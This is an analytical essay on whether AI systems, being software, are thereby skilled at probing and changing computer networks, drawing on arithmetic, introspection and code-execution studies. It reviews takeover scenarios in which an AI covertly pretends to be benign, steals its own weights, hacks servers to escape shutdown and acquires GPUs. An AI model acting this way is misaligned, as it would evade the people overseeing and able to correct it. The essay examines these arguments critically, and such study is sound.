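# Being made of software and being able to operate networks: two claims about AI

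## Two claims behind the phrase "native to software"

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over human society against people's wishes. Arguments that it could happen often include a step in which an AI system breaks into computers it has no permission to use. One common reason for expecting that step to be easy is that an AI system is software and computer networks run on software, so an AI system should find its way around a network more easily than a person would. The phrase "native to software" is shorthand for this reasoning.

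The phrase "native to software" joins two claims. The made-of-software claim is that a model, the core of an AI system, is a digital object consisting of stored numbers and the program that runs them. The competence claim is that a model can find out the state of a network and change it as intended. The made-of-software claim is true of every AI model, including one that only plays chess. The competence claim is true of some models, on some networks, to some degree, and finding out whether it is true of a given model requires testing it. The important question for the takeover argument is whether the made-of-software claim gives any reason to believe the competence claim.

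### What a model is, and what a network is

A language model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) together determine how the model turns input into output. Sable, a fictional model in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), has about four trillion weights, which take up about eight terabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with a copy of the file can run their own instance of Sable.

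The file does nothing until an ordinary program, the inference server, loads the weights and computes the model's output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. Its context window is the limited stretch of tokens it can take into account at once.

Text alone changes nothing on a network, so a model acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that another program reads as a request and carries out. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and manages its context. An agent is a model and its scaffold working in a loop towards a goal. When the AI is an agent, "AI is software" therefore covers several different things. The weights are data produced by training, while the inference server and the scaffold are conventional programs.

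A computer network is a set of machines that exchange data. Each machine has an address that other machines use to reach it. Machines offer services, which are programs that wait for requests and answer them, for example by sending web pages or storing mail. Many services answer only a requester who presents credentials, such as a password or a cryptographic key. The state of a network consists of many facts about which machines are running, what they offer, who may use them and what they hold. An administrator has to know many of these facts and be able to change some of them without breaking the rest. An intruder needs much the same knowledge but lacks the owner's permission. The competence claim covers both kinds of work.

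### Cyberattack as the way out of confinement

Anyone who argues that an AI system could overpower humanity has to explain why people couldn't just shut it down. The system runs on servers that a company owns, and the company can cut the power. One common answer is that the system could use cyberattacks to break into other machines and run a copy of itself where nobody is watching, then acquire money and more computing power.

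The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes an escape of this kind in its takeover scenario. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, summarises the phases. Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then plans covertly, pretends to be nice, escapes from human control if it needs to, and finally acts in the open. Bostrom credits such a system with "cognitive superpowers", including hacking. He counts a power as super only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. So Bostrom stipulates the skill at hacking, and he could stipulate the same skill for a mind made of anything else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly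 large gain in power. Applied to hacking, this means assuming that a much more intelligent system would be able to take control of other people's machines.

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), thinks the danger does not depend on superpowers. He supposes an AI system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky considers the objection that humans could switch the AIs off, and replies that a population this large would probably find property and servers that humans could not shut down. One way he suggests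 is to exploit security holes in the servers of the companies that run the AIs. He expects the AIs to find such holes because his impression is that "reasonably competent people can find many of them".

Karnofsky mainly compares AI to a huge and growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation "just by using the Internet". Those people are not software, so if the comparison persuades, it does so because of their skill and number. The digital nature of AI matters to his case mainly because it explains how there could be so many AIs.

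Yudkowsky and Soares include the same step in their story. Sable first gets a copy of its weights out of the company that made it, then obtains 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) to run them on. The company had used 200,000 for its big overnight run. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways each part could happen and say that it does not matter which one works. In their account, Sable has the ability because the company had given it "extensive training on difficult hacking challenges" so that it would write more secure code for customers. The story is fiction, and they say they made up the details, so it is not evidence about how hard such a theft would be. But it does show that two of the most alarmed writers on the subject attributed a model's hacking skill to its training.

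### Four senses of "native"

A native of Lisbon comes from there, and a native speaker of Portuguese learned it as a child. Neither fact has to do with what the person consists of. When the word moves over to AI and networks, it can mean at least four things:

- Same stuff: the model and the network both consist of digital data and programs.
- Direct perception: the model takes in the state of the network without having to interpret ambiguous signals.
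- Skilled action: the model can change the network as intended.
- Learning: the model got its abilities by practising on software and networks, or from records of other people's work on them.

Plain statements of the same-stuff sense are easy to find. The security technologist Bruce Schneier opens the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) by observing that AI "consists of software" and runs on computers. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, comes closer to drawing a conclusion from this in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which calls the cyber domain "intrinsically digital" and therefore "naturally amenable to incorporating AI advances". This claim is about how readily a field of activity takes up a technology. Lohn supports it partly with the point that digital domains yield training data easily, which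 belongs to the learning sense.

Lohn also leaves open how competent AI will be. He considers several degrees of advancement, from the status quo through "reliable and independent" and "expert" to systems that break present limits. AI is equally digital at every level, so being digital cannot explain the differences in competence. He also concludes that the domain is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

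The clearest defence of direct perception is Dubber and Lazar's 2025 paper on autonomous cyber weapons, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They complain that writers on AI safety derive the danger from the nature of a misaligned superintelligence and neglect what is special about cyberspace. One such feature, they argue, is its legibility, which helps them answer the objection that autonomous systems are brittle and misread unfamiliar situations. A self-driving car has to work out from camera images whether a shape is a child or a shadow, whereas data on a network travels in packets, small units that follow published rules, and each packet "already carries semantic labels in header fields". They also cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of a few hundred kilobytes each that reached computers around the world in 2017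 and did more than 14 billion dollars of damage without any capacity to adapt. Yudkowsky's much older idea of a "codic cortex", a sense for code comparable to sight, is another version of the direct perception claim.

The point about labels is a good one, and labels do give software an easier start on a network than a robot has on a street, but they do not describe the whole state of the network. A header can give a packet's origin and destination, but not what a machine is for or which of a thousand machines matters to the business that owns them. The 2017 worms are weaker evidence still, since the people who wrote them had decided in advance what they would do. Dubber and Lazar allow that the brittleness objection "cannot be dismissed". Elsewhere in the paper they call autonomous decision-making over a whole operation the weakest link, and they warn that success in constrained and legible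 contests does not represent the messiness of real cyberspace. That warning is in tension with the claim that cyberspace is legible, but the two are consistent if single packets are legible and an organisation's network as a whole is not. Lohn's list of propositions about cyber conflict, most of which he takes from other scholars, supports this reading, since it includes the claims that cyberspace is "unfathomably complex" and that cyber conflict is hard to observe directly.

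Claims about skilled action are often really claims about access. On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* by saying that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation", and that an AI with direct use of the internet can do "anything a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer". A connection gives an AI the same reach as a hacker, but the AI also needs the hacker's skill to get the same results, and they take that skill for granted. In the book they go further and deny that the world divides into a digital realm and a material one. They write that what an AI can do depends on what it can affect through connected devices, just as a person's power depends on what their hands can affect. If they are right, an AI can't be native to a separate digital realm, because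 there isn't one.

Schneier titles a section of his essay "AIs as Natural Hackers". In his account, AI systems find hacks "naturally" because they optimise towards a goal and do not share the unstated understanding that keeps people within the spirit of the rules. By a hack he means any clever and unintended exploitation of a system of rules, and the tax code is one of his favourite examples. Computers add speed, scale and scope to the hacking. But his reason for calling AIs natural hackers would apply to loopholes in tax law as much as to bugs in a program, so it is different from the claim that AI is at home in software.

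His essay also describes a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Automated systems had ten hours to find and repair weaknesses in custom-written software, and to exploit those of their rivals. A system called Mayhem beat the other six finalists, then entered the human contest at the same conference and came last. Mayhem was as much a piece of software as any AI agent of 2026, so being software was not enough to make it competitive with the human teams. Schneier guessed that machines would routinely beat those teams in less than a decade because the core technologies were improving.

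Other software can also limit how fast an AI works. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to run as millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but he notes that the response time of the physical world or of the software it interacts with might slow it down. If so, the AI would have to wait for other people's software as a person does.

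Only the learning sense explains why an AI would be competent. Sable's training on hacking challenges is learning of this kind. This sense is also close to Schneier's condition for an AI to optimise anything, which is that someone must formalise the rules of the environment in a way the computer can use, set a goal, and provide feedback on how well the system is doing. Go meets this condition easily, and Schneier says essay writing does too for the early language model GPT-3, because its "world" is just text. A network might meet it well or badly, depending on what its owners have recorded and how easy it is to tell whether the system has succeeded.

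### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers sets out the inference from "made of software" to "good at cyberattack" in full. Written out so that each step leads to the next, it looks like this:

1. An AI model is a digital object: stored numbers plus the program that runs them.
2. A computer network is digital as well: machines that run programs and exchange data.
3. So a model and a network consist of the same stuff.
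4. Anything that consists of the same stuff as its surroundings perceives those surroundings directly.
5. So a model perceives networks directly.
6. Anything that perceives its surroundings directly can act on them skilfully.
7. So a model can find out the state of a network and change it as intended.
8. Breaking into a network is a matter of finding out its state and changing it.
9. So cyberattack would come easily to an AI system, and a confined one could use it to get resources.

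Steps 1 to 3 are true if we read "stuff" loosely enough to ignore the cables. The same-stuff sense of "native" supports the argument only up to step 3.

Step 4 moves the argument from the same-stuff sense to direct perception. It is a general principle about how substance relates to perception, and none of the writers above defends it. Dubber and Lazar defend something like step 5 without relying on step 4. Their evidence is that protocols have published rules and packets have labels. That would make networks legible to anyone who knows the protocols and can see the traffic, including a human engineer with a program that displays packets.

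The unsupported move from perception to skill comes at step 6. Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample while discussing something else. In chess and Go, the rules are fully known and both players can see the whole board, yet a superior opponent can still make moves that shock you. A beginner playing a grandmaster has all the information about the position but lacks the skill to use it. Similarly, a model with a perfect view of a network might not know what to do there.

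A defender of the argument who is challenged on step 4 or step 6 will probably reply that today's models have learned from enormous amounts of code and technical writing, and that developers train them on computer tasks. This is a much better reason to expect competence, but it is a new argument that doesn't rely on steps 1 to 3. It assumes that a given model had this kind of training and that such training produces skill on real networks. A model trained only on poetry would also satisfy steps 1 to 3, and nobody would expect it to run a network. Being digital might make the right training cheaper to provide, as Lohn suggests, but the amount and kind of training would still determine the model's skill.

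Step 9 adds a gap unrelated to the word "native". A model could satisfy step 7 on a quiet test network and still fail against an owner who is defending a real one. Lohn collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict, including that they determine the digital terrain and can observe their own networks, and nine that attackers have it. An agent also needs a connection before it can use whatever skill it has. In the story, Sable spends its overnight run inside a datacentre, on 200,000 processors, with hacking skills already in its weights but no internet connection. It has several plans open to it and settles on one that ends with waiting for the company to provide a connection.

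## Why being made of software does not bring skill with software

Step 4 of that argument assumes that being made of the same stuff as something lets you perceive it directly. An objection to this step is older than language models. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and guessed "Perhaps not".

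Hofstadter expected a thinking program to add slowly, even though computers add quickly. In a review of the book for the journal *Auslegung*, William Davis quotes Hofstadter's play on Descartes: "I think, therefore I have no access to the level where I sum." Hofstadter compared the program to a person, whose neurons do elaborate calculations that the person can't use directly to total a grocery bill. People add with concepts instead, such as digits, carrying, and the remembered fact that 7 and 8 make 15. The program would also treat the number two as a concept, and its many associations (pairs, evenness, the shape of the numeral) would slow the program's sums down.

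Hofstadter also considered fixing this by building a calculator into the program. He thought the machine would then have a reliable but mindless part and an intelligent but fallible one. The intelligent part would still have to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer, so the whole machine would be about as trustworthy as a person with a calculator.

### Parts and wholes

The general mistake here is the fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. Every brick in a wall may be light enough to lift with one hand, but the wall isn't. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. If every part of a bridge is steel, the bridge is steel, and a system with only digital parts is a digital system, so it is safe to say that AI is made of software. Skills, such as doing sums quickly, don't carry over this way.

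The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969) draws a distinction that makes the mistake easier to spot. Personal-level explanations concern what a person feels, believes or does, while subpersonal explanations concern the brain and nervous system. Dennett's main example is pain. When someone touches a hot stove, they feel pain and pull their hand away. Their nerves carry impulses and their muscles contract, but no nerve feels pain, and a complete list of the impulses would not include it. Both explanations can be true at once, but applying a fact from one level to the other leads to errors.

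The distinction between a whole system and its parts applies to a language model even if the model isn't a person. The model as a whole answers questions, and its answers about a sum or how to configure a server can be right or wrong. Underneath, processors multiply weights by other numbers and add up the results. Computers are good at arithmetic in the sense that their processors do it reliably, which doesn't guarantee that the model will answer a sum correctly.

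A true description of a system's parts can leave open what the whole can do. Language models are an unusually clear example. An engineer can record every multiplication inside a model, in detail nobody can get from a brain, but developers still have to run tests to find out whether the model can do long division. Davis complains that Hofstadter's account of levels never explains how thoughts arise from a brain, and that the picture of thoughts "floating" on hardware remains a metaphor. He may well be right, but the point about skill doesn't depend on a theory of mind.

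Davis also highlights the book's question of whether we can describe the activity of a mind's symbols without mentioning neurons, which raises a different problem for the phrase "native to software". If we can, then in principle thought could run on other hardware, such as a computer. People who expect AI systems to think as well as humans generally accept something like this. But if the material makes no difference to whether a system can think, it is hard to see why the material alone should decide what the system is good at. For example, a mind copied faithfully from neurons to silicon would keep its gaps in knowledge.

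### Four cases

The two properties can come apart in both directions:

| | Can find out the state of a network and change it as intended | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Made of software** | A language-model agent that administers a network successfully | A protein-folding model |
| **Not made of software** | A human network engineer | A violinist who has never configured a router |

A protein-folding model takes the sequence of a protein and predicts its three-dimensional shape. It may run on the same processors as a language model, in the same datacentre, connected to thousands of other machines, but it can't do anything with them. Its inputs are sequences and its outputs are positions of atoms, so it can't even represent a password.

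Since all four combinations of the two properties exist, neither property implies the other. Being software might still make competence more likely for some reason other than cheaper training. The phrase "native to software" suggests one such reason, that a digital mind has some kind of inside access to digital machinery. If such access exists, it should affect how well the mind does arithmetic.

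### Arithmetic as a test

Arithmetic is a favourable test for the idea of inside access, because a model's own hardware does arithmetic constantly. A model multiplies by each of its weights roughly once per token, so Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 873 million weights, does several hundred million multiplications per token. A network is a less favourable case, because its machines belong to someone else and the model doesn't run on them.

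Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested this model on arithmetic. The processor running the model multiplied correctly throughout, but without working step by step, the model got 15 of 20 products of two-digit numbers right, 8 of 20 products of four-digit numbers, and none of the products of six-digit numbers. It also got none of 20 sums of ten-digit numbers right.

Much larger models used to have similar trouble. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) cites a report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without an external calculator. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier controlled tests in which accuracy dropped quickly as the numbers got longer and needed more carries. Small changes to the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one, even with settings that removed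 randomness from the model's output.

The leading models have improved a great deal since then. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of them on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators, Python or any other tool. They ran some of the models twice, once with as little reasoning as possible and once with as much as possible, where reasoning means text that a model writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 got these shares of exact answers, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets:

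| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% (21) | 98.4% (3,779) |
| Multiplication | 14.2% (21) | 97.8% (8,749) |
| Division | 6.6% (22) | 91.4% (16,165) |

Kreitner and colleagues can't see what a company's servers do while a model answers, so they can't rule out hidden calculators, and they treat the results for such models as upper limits. But the gap between the columns would be odd if GPT-5 could use a calculator, or the arithmetic of its own processors. The hardware was equally digital in both settings, which differed in how much working the model could write down. With 21 tokens, GPT-5 had to produce a long product more or less in one go, and on average it got the first four or five digits right before its first mistake. With thousands of tokens, it could work the product out in steps, as people do on paper.

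By the end of October 2026, models did better still. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model had up to 32,768 tokens per problem for its reasoning and answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and failed only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Gemini 4 Argon solved 9 of the 20 longest sums and ran out of tokens on most of the others. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and looked like the right ones. This is a single-author preprint with one run per problem, so a gap of a few problems between two models means little.

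Language models can now do arithmetic. Few people could multiply two 20-digit numbers on paper twenty times without a mistake. For the levels argument, though, the relevant comparison is with the model's own hardware. A processor that handles 64 bits at a time needs about 52 additions to add two thousand-digit numbers, and it gets them right. When a leading model wrote down a wrong sum, its processors had done an enormous number of correct additions to produce each token.

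Much of the improvement came from training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* gives a small example. Its models first learned from multiplication problems, only some of which (for instance 10 or 25 percent) showed the steps of the schoolbook method. Reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards right answers, then raised their accuracy from about 0 to 100 percent.

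### How a model adds

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) also summarises several studies that looked inside models to see how they get their answers. In one, models represented numbers with periodic waves of different frequencies. Some layers used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while others used fast waves to track remainders, such as whether a number is even. For 47 + 38, such a model could estimate that the answer is in the eighties and use the 7 and the 8 to work out that it ends in 5. Another study found that models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and build the helix for a sum by manipulating the helices of the two numbers.

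*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds that models process hundreds, tens and units along separate pathways. Even models that read a number like 147 as a single token, such as Meta's Llama 3, do this, so the separation isn't just a result of how the text is split into tokens. The four models in the study were between 98.5 and 100 percent accurate on simple additions.

A processor adds by combining bits and passing on carries according to a fixed circuit. It does this exactly as designed, and its sums produce the waves and helices that the model uses to add in a very different way.

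The mistakes also differ from those of a faulty circuit. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, of at most three digits by four, and had them answer without any intermediate steps. Accuracy ranged from 25.0 to 60.8 percent. When Qwen3.5-2B, a larger relative of the model above, got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly even or odd 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. The model seems to have preserved whether the digit was even or odd despite getting the digit itself wrong. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern, although Bolton and colleagues point out that these models may have been too inaccurate for one to appear. The same hardware can run all five models, so the differences between them have to come from how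 their makers built and trained them.

A model can also be wrong about its own method. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can fail to describe accurately the mechanisms they use for calculation. He also notes that training data contains many descriptions by people of their own thoughts, which a model can imitate whether or not it has looked inward. For example, many people online explain addition by carrying the one, so we should expect a model to give that sort of explanation however it computed the sum. If a model had free access to the computations it uses to add, its explanations ought to be more accurate.

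### Hofstadter's record as a forecaster

Hofstadter's authority is not enough reason to accept the levels argument, because the same list of questions contains a famous wrong prediction. He guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, calls this forecast thoroughly disproved. He was writing about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which had by then lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov and later won the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had no concept of poetry and couldn't even determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

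Davis nevertheless thinks Hofstadter was right about something deeper, a reasoner's ability to step back from a problem and look at it from a higher level. In his view, Kasparov won the first match by doing this and finding the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov's loss in the rematch greatly weakened that example, though Davis had already allowed that a later program might win and thought the point would still hold.

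Hofstadter has since admitted to a larger surprise. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying he would never have thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this shows he was naive.

His guess about adding was also partly right. He thought that a thinking machine might add as slowly as a person, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gets three quarters of its long sums right in about 21 tokens, which is far faster than anyone could do them on paper. He was right that the machine would not add as quickly and reliably as its circuits do.

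The argument from levels doesn't depend on the accuracy of Hofstadter's forecasts. Its premises are that a system's parts can have abilities that the whole lacks, and that the whole needs some connection to those abilities before it can use them. Anyone can check both premises against the arithmetic results. Hofstadter's chess forecast was wrong because he overlooked a similar point. He assumed that unbeatable chess would require general intelligence, but Deep Blue achieved the chess without the general intelligence. Someone who assumes that a digital system must be skilled with networks is likewise assuming that one trait must come with another.

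### Connecting the levels on purpose

Engineers can connect a model to exact arithmetic if they set out to. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) widened two small language models and wrote circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication directly into their weights, using no training examples or outside calculator. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits were right 99.17 percent of the time in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and every time in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Conventional fine-tuning of the same models on 12,800 examples reached 42.2 and 61.7 percent, respectively. Like *Sketchpad*, this is a single-author preprint.

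Kreitner and colleagues turned each number in a model's input into a single token that carries the number's bits, laid out in a floating-point format that ordinary processors use. Small language models trained on these tokens learned nearly perfect algorithms for the basic arithmetic operations. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers anyway, but the number in a user's question arrives as text, and the format of the numbers inside the model doesn't help it add that number. Putting the bits into the input did help.

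The layout of a calculation can matter far more than the size of the network that performs it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports on a 321-parameter network that learned from numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied without error at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 2.7 million times as many parameters and got no six-digit products right.

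Mohsenvand built his own system, Sketchpad, around this same Qwen model, and it closely resembles the two-part machine that Hofstadter described. The model is given a window of three cells from a sheet and works out one step of a pencil-and-paper calculation. An ordinary program then writes down the result and moves the window. Only 2,446 views can occur in the window, so Mohsenvand could check them all. Before training, the model got 12 of them right, in a format that was new to it. After he added and trained a small set of extra weights, it got them all right. He proves that this makes the model's steps exact for numbers of any length, assuming the surrounding program is correct. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in his comparison, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

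He then trained a version that can hold a conversation and decide when to use the sheet. It wrote down the right calculation for 92.8 percent of word problems of a kind it had not seen before. For the other 7 percent or so, the model set up the wrong sum, so the answer would be wrong even though the sheet calculated correctly. The new version also scored 5.8 percentage points lower than the original model on a fresh set of grade-school word problems. A larger model would no doubt translate word problems better, but exact arithmetic can't correct a wrongly chosen sum, whatever the model's size.

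These systems show that access is possible, so "no access" is too strong as a law about minds. In each case, somebody picked an ability and built or trained a connection to it. Each connection covers only what it was built for, so a circuit for six-digit arithmetic doesn't change how well a model operates networks. People usually connect a model to a network by giving it tools.

### What models can report about themselves

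"No access" is also too strong because some models can occasionally report on their own internal states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, has tested this on the company's Claude models.

Whether a model can detect its own internal states is hard to test by conversation, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it detects anything. Lindsey therefore added a known pattern to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. To get the pattern, he recorded the activations while the model read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference roughly represents "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one example, before writing anything that could have given the answer away, Claude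 Opus 4.1 replied that it seemed to detect an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20 percent of trials, and only when Lindsey injected the pattern at the right layer and strength. Other models did worse. Control trials are essential because a model that always claimed to notice something would otherwise get a perfect score for detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt and tells the model that half of the trials are controls. A language model then judges whether the tested model noticed an injected thought and whether it named the right one.

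Lindsey sets four conditions before he counts a report as introspection:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence must run inside the model, and not through text that it has already written.
- The model must have registered the state in some way before describing it, as opposed to simply blurting out the word that the injection made more likely.

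He says he has no direct evidence for the last condition. To get indirect evidence, he asks the model whether it notices anything unusual, because the word "shouting" alone does not answer that question.

In another experiment he put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into its activations from before the reply, the model treated the word as intended. So the model seems to check what it said against some trace of what it was about to say. He also asked models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something such as aquariums. The pattern for that word was stronger in their activations when he told them to think about it, but it was still present when he told them not to.

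This is real but weak evidence of limited introspection, and it counts against a literal reading of Hofstadter's line. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He could verify that a model had detected the injection and named the right concept, but not the rest of its description of the experience, which may have been made up. The injections are also unlike anything that happens to a model in normal use. However, the two most capable models he tested, both from 2025, did best, so newer ones may well do better.

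Noticing a concept such as loudness is still far from reading a weight or finding out what the inference server is doing. Even if a future model could report every number in its own weights and every step of the program that runs it, those reports would describe only one file and one program. They would not show which machines on a hospital's network were running, or what restarting one of them would break, because those facts are not in the file.

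## What it would take to perceive code and network traffic directly

A model has to get facts about other machines from outside itself, and step 5 of the numbered argument was that it perceives these facts directly. Yudkowsky worked out what direct perception might mean for an AI in *What is a codic cortex?*, a message he sent to a mailing list in 2000, long before language models could program. He described a part of an AI that would do for code what the visual cortex does for sight.

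### A sense for code

Yudkowsky intends the comparison to be exact. The visual cortex picks out edges, then surfaces and objects, before a person thinks about what the objects are for. A codic cortex would pick out small features of a program and build up to larger ones. One of his small features is a place where a program follows a stored address without checking that there is one. A large feature might be modularity, the division of a program into parts that work independently. The codic cortex would not write programs or choose goals for them.

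A human programmer reads an unfamiliar tic-tac-toe program line by line, recalls what each line does, and works out that the program plays tic-tac-toe. Unless the program is very small, the programmer soon loses track and starts to analyse what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself. The Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* compares the human programmer to a blind painter who creates a picture one pixel at a time. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code and its larger features at once, as far as its working memory allowed. One way to build this, Yudkowsky suggests, is to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to get a rough picture of what the line does.

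Plenty of software handles code without meeting this standard. Yudkowsky rules out optimising compilers, which translate programs into fast machine instructions, and decompilers, which translate in the other direction. He also denies that Deep Blue had a sense for chess, because as he understood its design, it evaluated boards one at a time and would not have detected a pattern that recurred across its search. He thinks a sense must belong to a larger system that forms concepts from what it takes in. On this view, being made of code is not enough to perceive code, since a compiler is made of code and spends all its time processing it.

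In a longer design for a general AI, Yudkowsky proposed a test based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and the twenty-eighth, and so on down. An iterative program starts at the beginning and adds its way up, keeping only the last two numbers. The simplest recursive version makes well over a million calls, while the iterative one needs about thirty steps. A codic cortex should still register them as the same algorithm, just as we see the same chess pawn when someone tilts it, even though the light reaching every part of the eye has changed. Presumably it should also register the difference in how much computation they need, since we can see which way the pawn is leaning.

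Yudkowsky treats this sense as something designers have to build. Most of the complexity of human vision goes into reconstructing solid objects from the light they reflect. He would start a young AI in a small virtual world, such as a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and feed its senses directly from the data structures that make up that world. The AI would then have accurate, though perhaps incomplete, information about its surroundings and would not need to reconstruct them from indirect signals. He sees little point in programmers degrading the signal and then writing extra code to recover what they removed.

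The AI perceives the Go board directly because the programmers who built the board connected the AI to it. Nobody has made such a connection for an AI on somebody else's network. The network's owner may have kept poor records, and an intruder would have even less information than the owner.

Code may also be poorly suited to a sense like this. Vision can safely discard detail because one patch of a wall is much like the next, but changing a single character can reverse what a program does. It is also mathematically impossible for a general procedure to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky's design partly addresses this limit. He thinks a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong features, because human vision is also suited to the kinds of scenes people actually encounter. A sense suited to ordinary human code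 could be very useful but still miss something in a program written to deceive.

### What language models have learned about programs

Today's language models might have learned part of a codic cortex from training on code, though nobody designed one for them. Researchers look for this with probes, simple classifiers that they train to read a particular fact from a model's activations. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) summarises several such studies. In one, Jin and Rinard trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, and their probes recovered the running program's current and future states. An older study by Troshin and Chirkova found that code models represented syntax and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing, which is what the Fibonacci test measures.

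*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to Yudkowsky's test. Each model received a description of a program, then lost access to the description before it began to write. The strongest coders among the 26 models could often still write a working program from what they had already computed about the task.

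Christensen and colleagues then edited that stored state. Suppose a model is about to write a program that adds up the digits of a number. A researcher can take the model's average state for multiplying the digits, subtract its average state for adding them, and insert the difference. The averages came from prompts about other programming languages, yet the model generally wrote a correct program for the new task in the language it had been about to use. Other edits changed the language, or switched the program between recursion and iteration. Changing all three at once was much harder.

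These models therefore represent what a program computes separately from whether it uses recursion. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect, so not all language models make this separation. But the experiment used four tasks that the models could already do, and it selected models whose stored state was easy to access. It also tested them on programs they were about to write from an English description, whereas a codic cortex would have to recognise the shared algorithm in code that someone else had written.

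A more practical test is to show a model a program and an input and ask what the program will do, without letting the model run it. CRUXEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, took 684 of them and made ten new inputs for each. The last column gives the share of programs for which a model predicted every output correctly:

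| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Every input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

Spiess and colleagues also rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another or giving the variables irrelevant names. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99 to about 76 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro still scored 96 percent after the changes to the code and 98 percent after the renaming. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at recognising the same program in a new form. However, the tests used each company's default settings, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.2's training data may also have included the original questions.

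All three models did worse on inputs that make a program fail with an error, which are usually the cases that matter to someone repairing a system. GPT-5 Nano identified the right error 72 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49 percent and GPT-5.2 15 percent. Spiess and colleagues suspect that, because the prompt asked for an output, the models sometimes gave a plausible one instead of an error.

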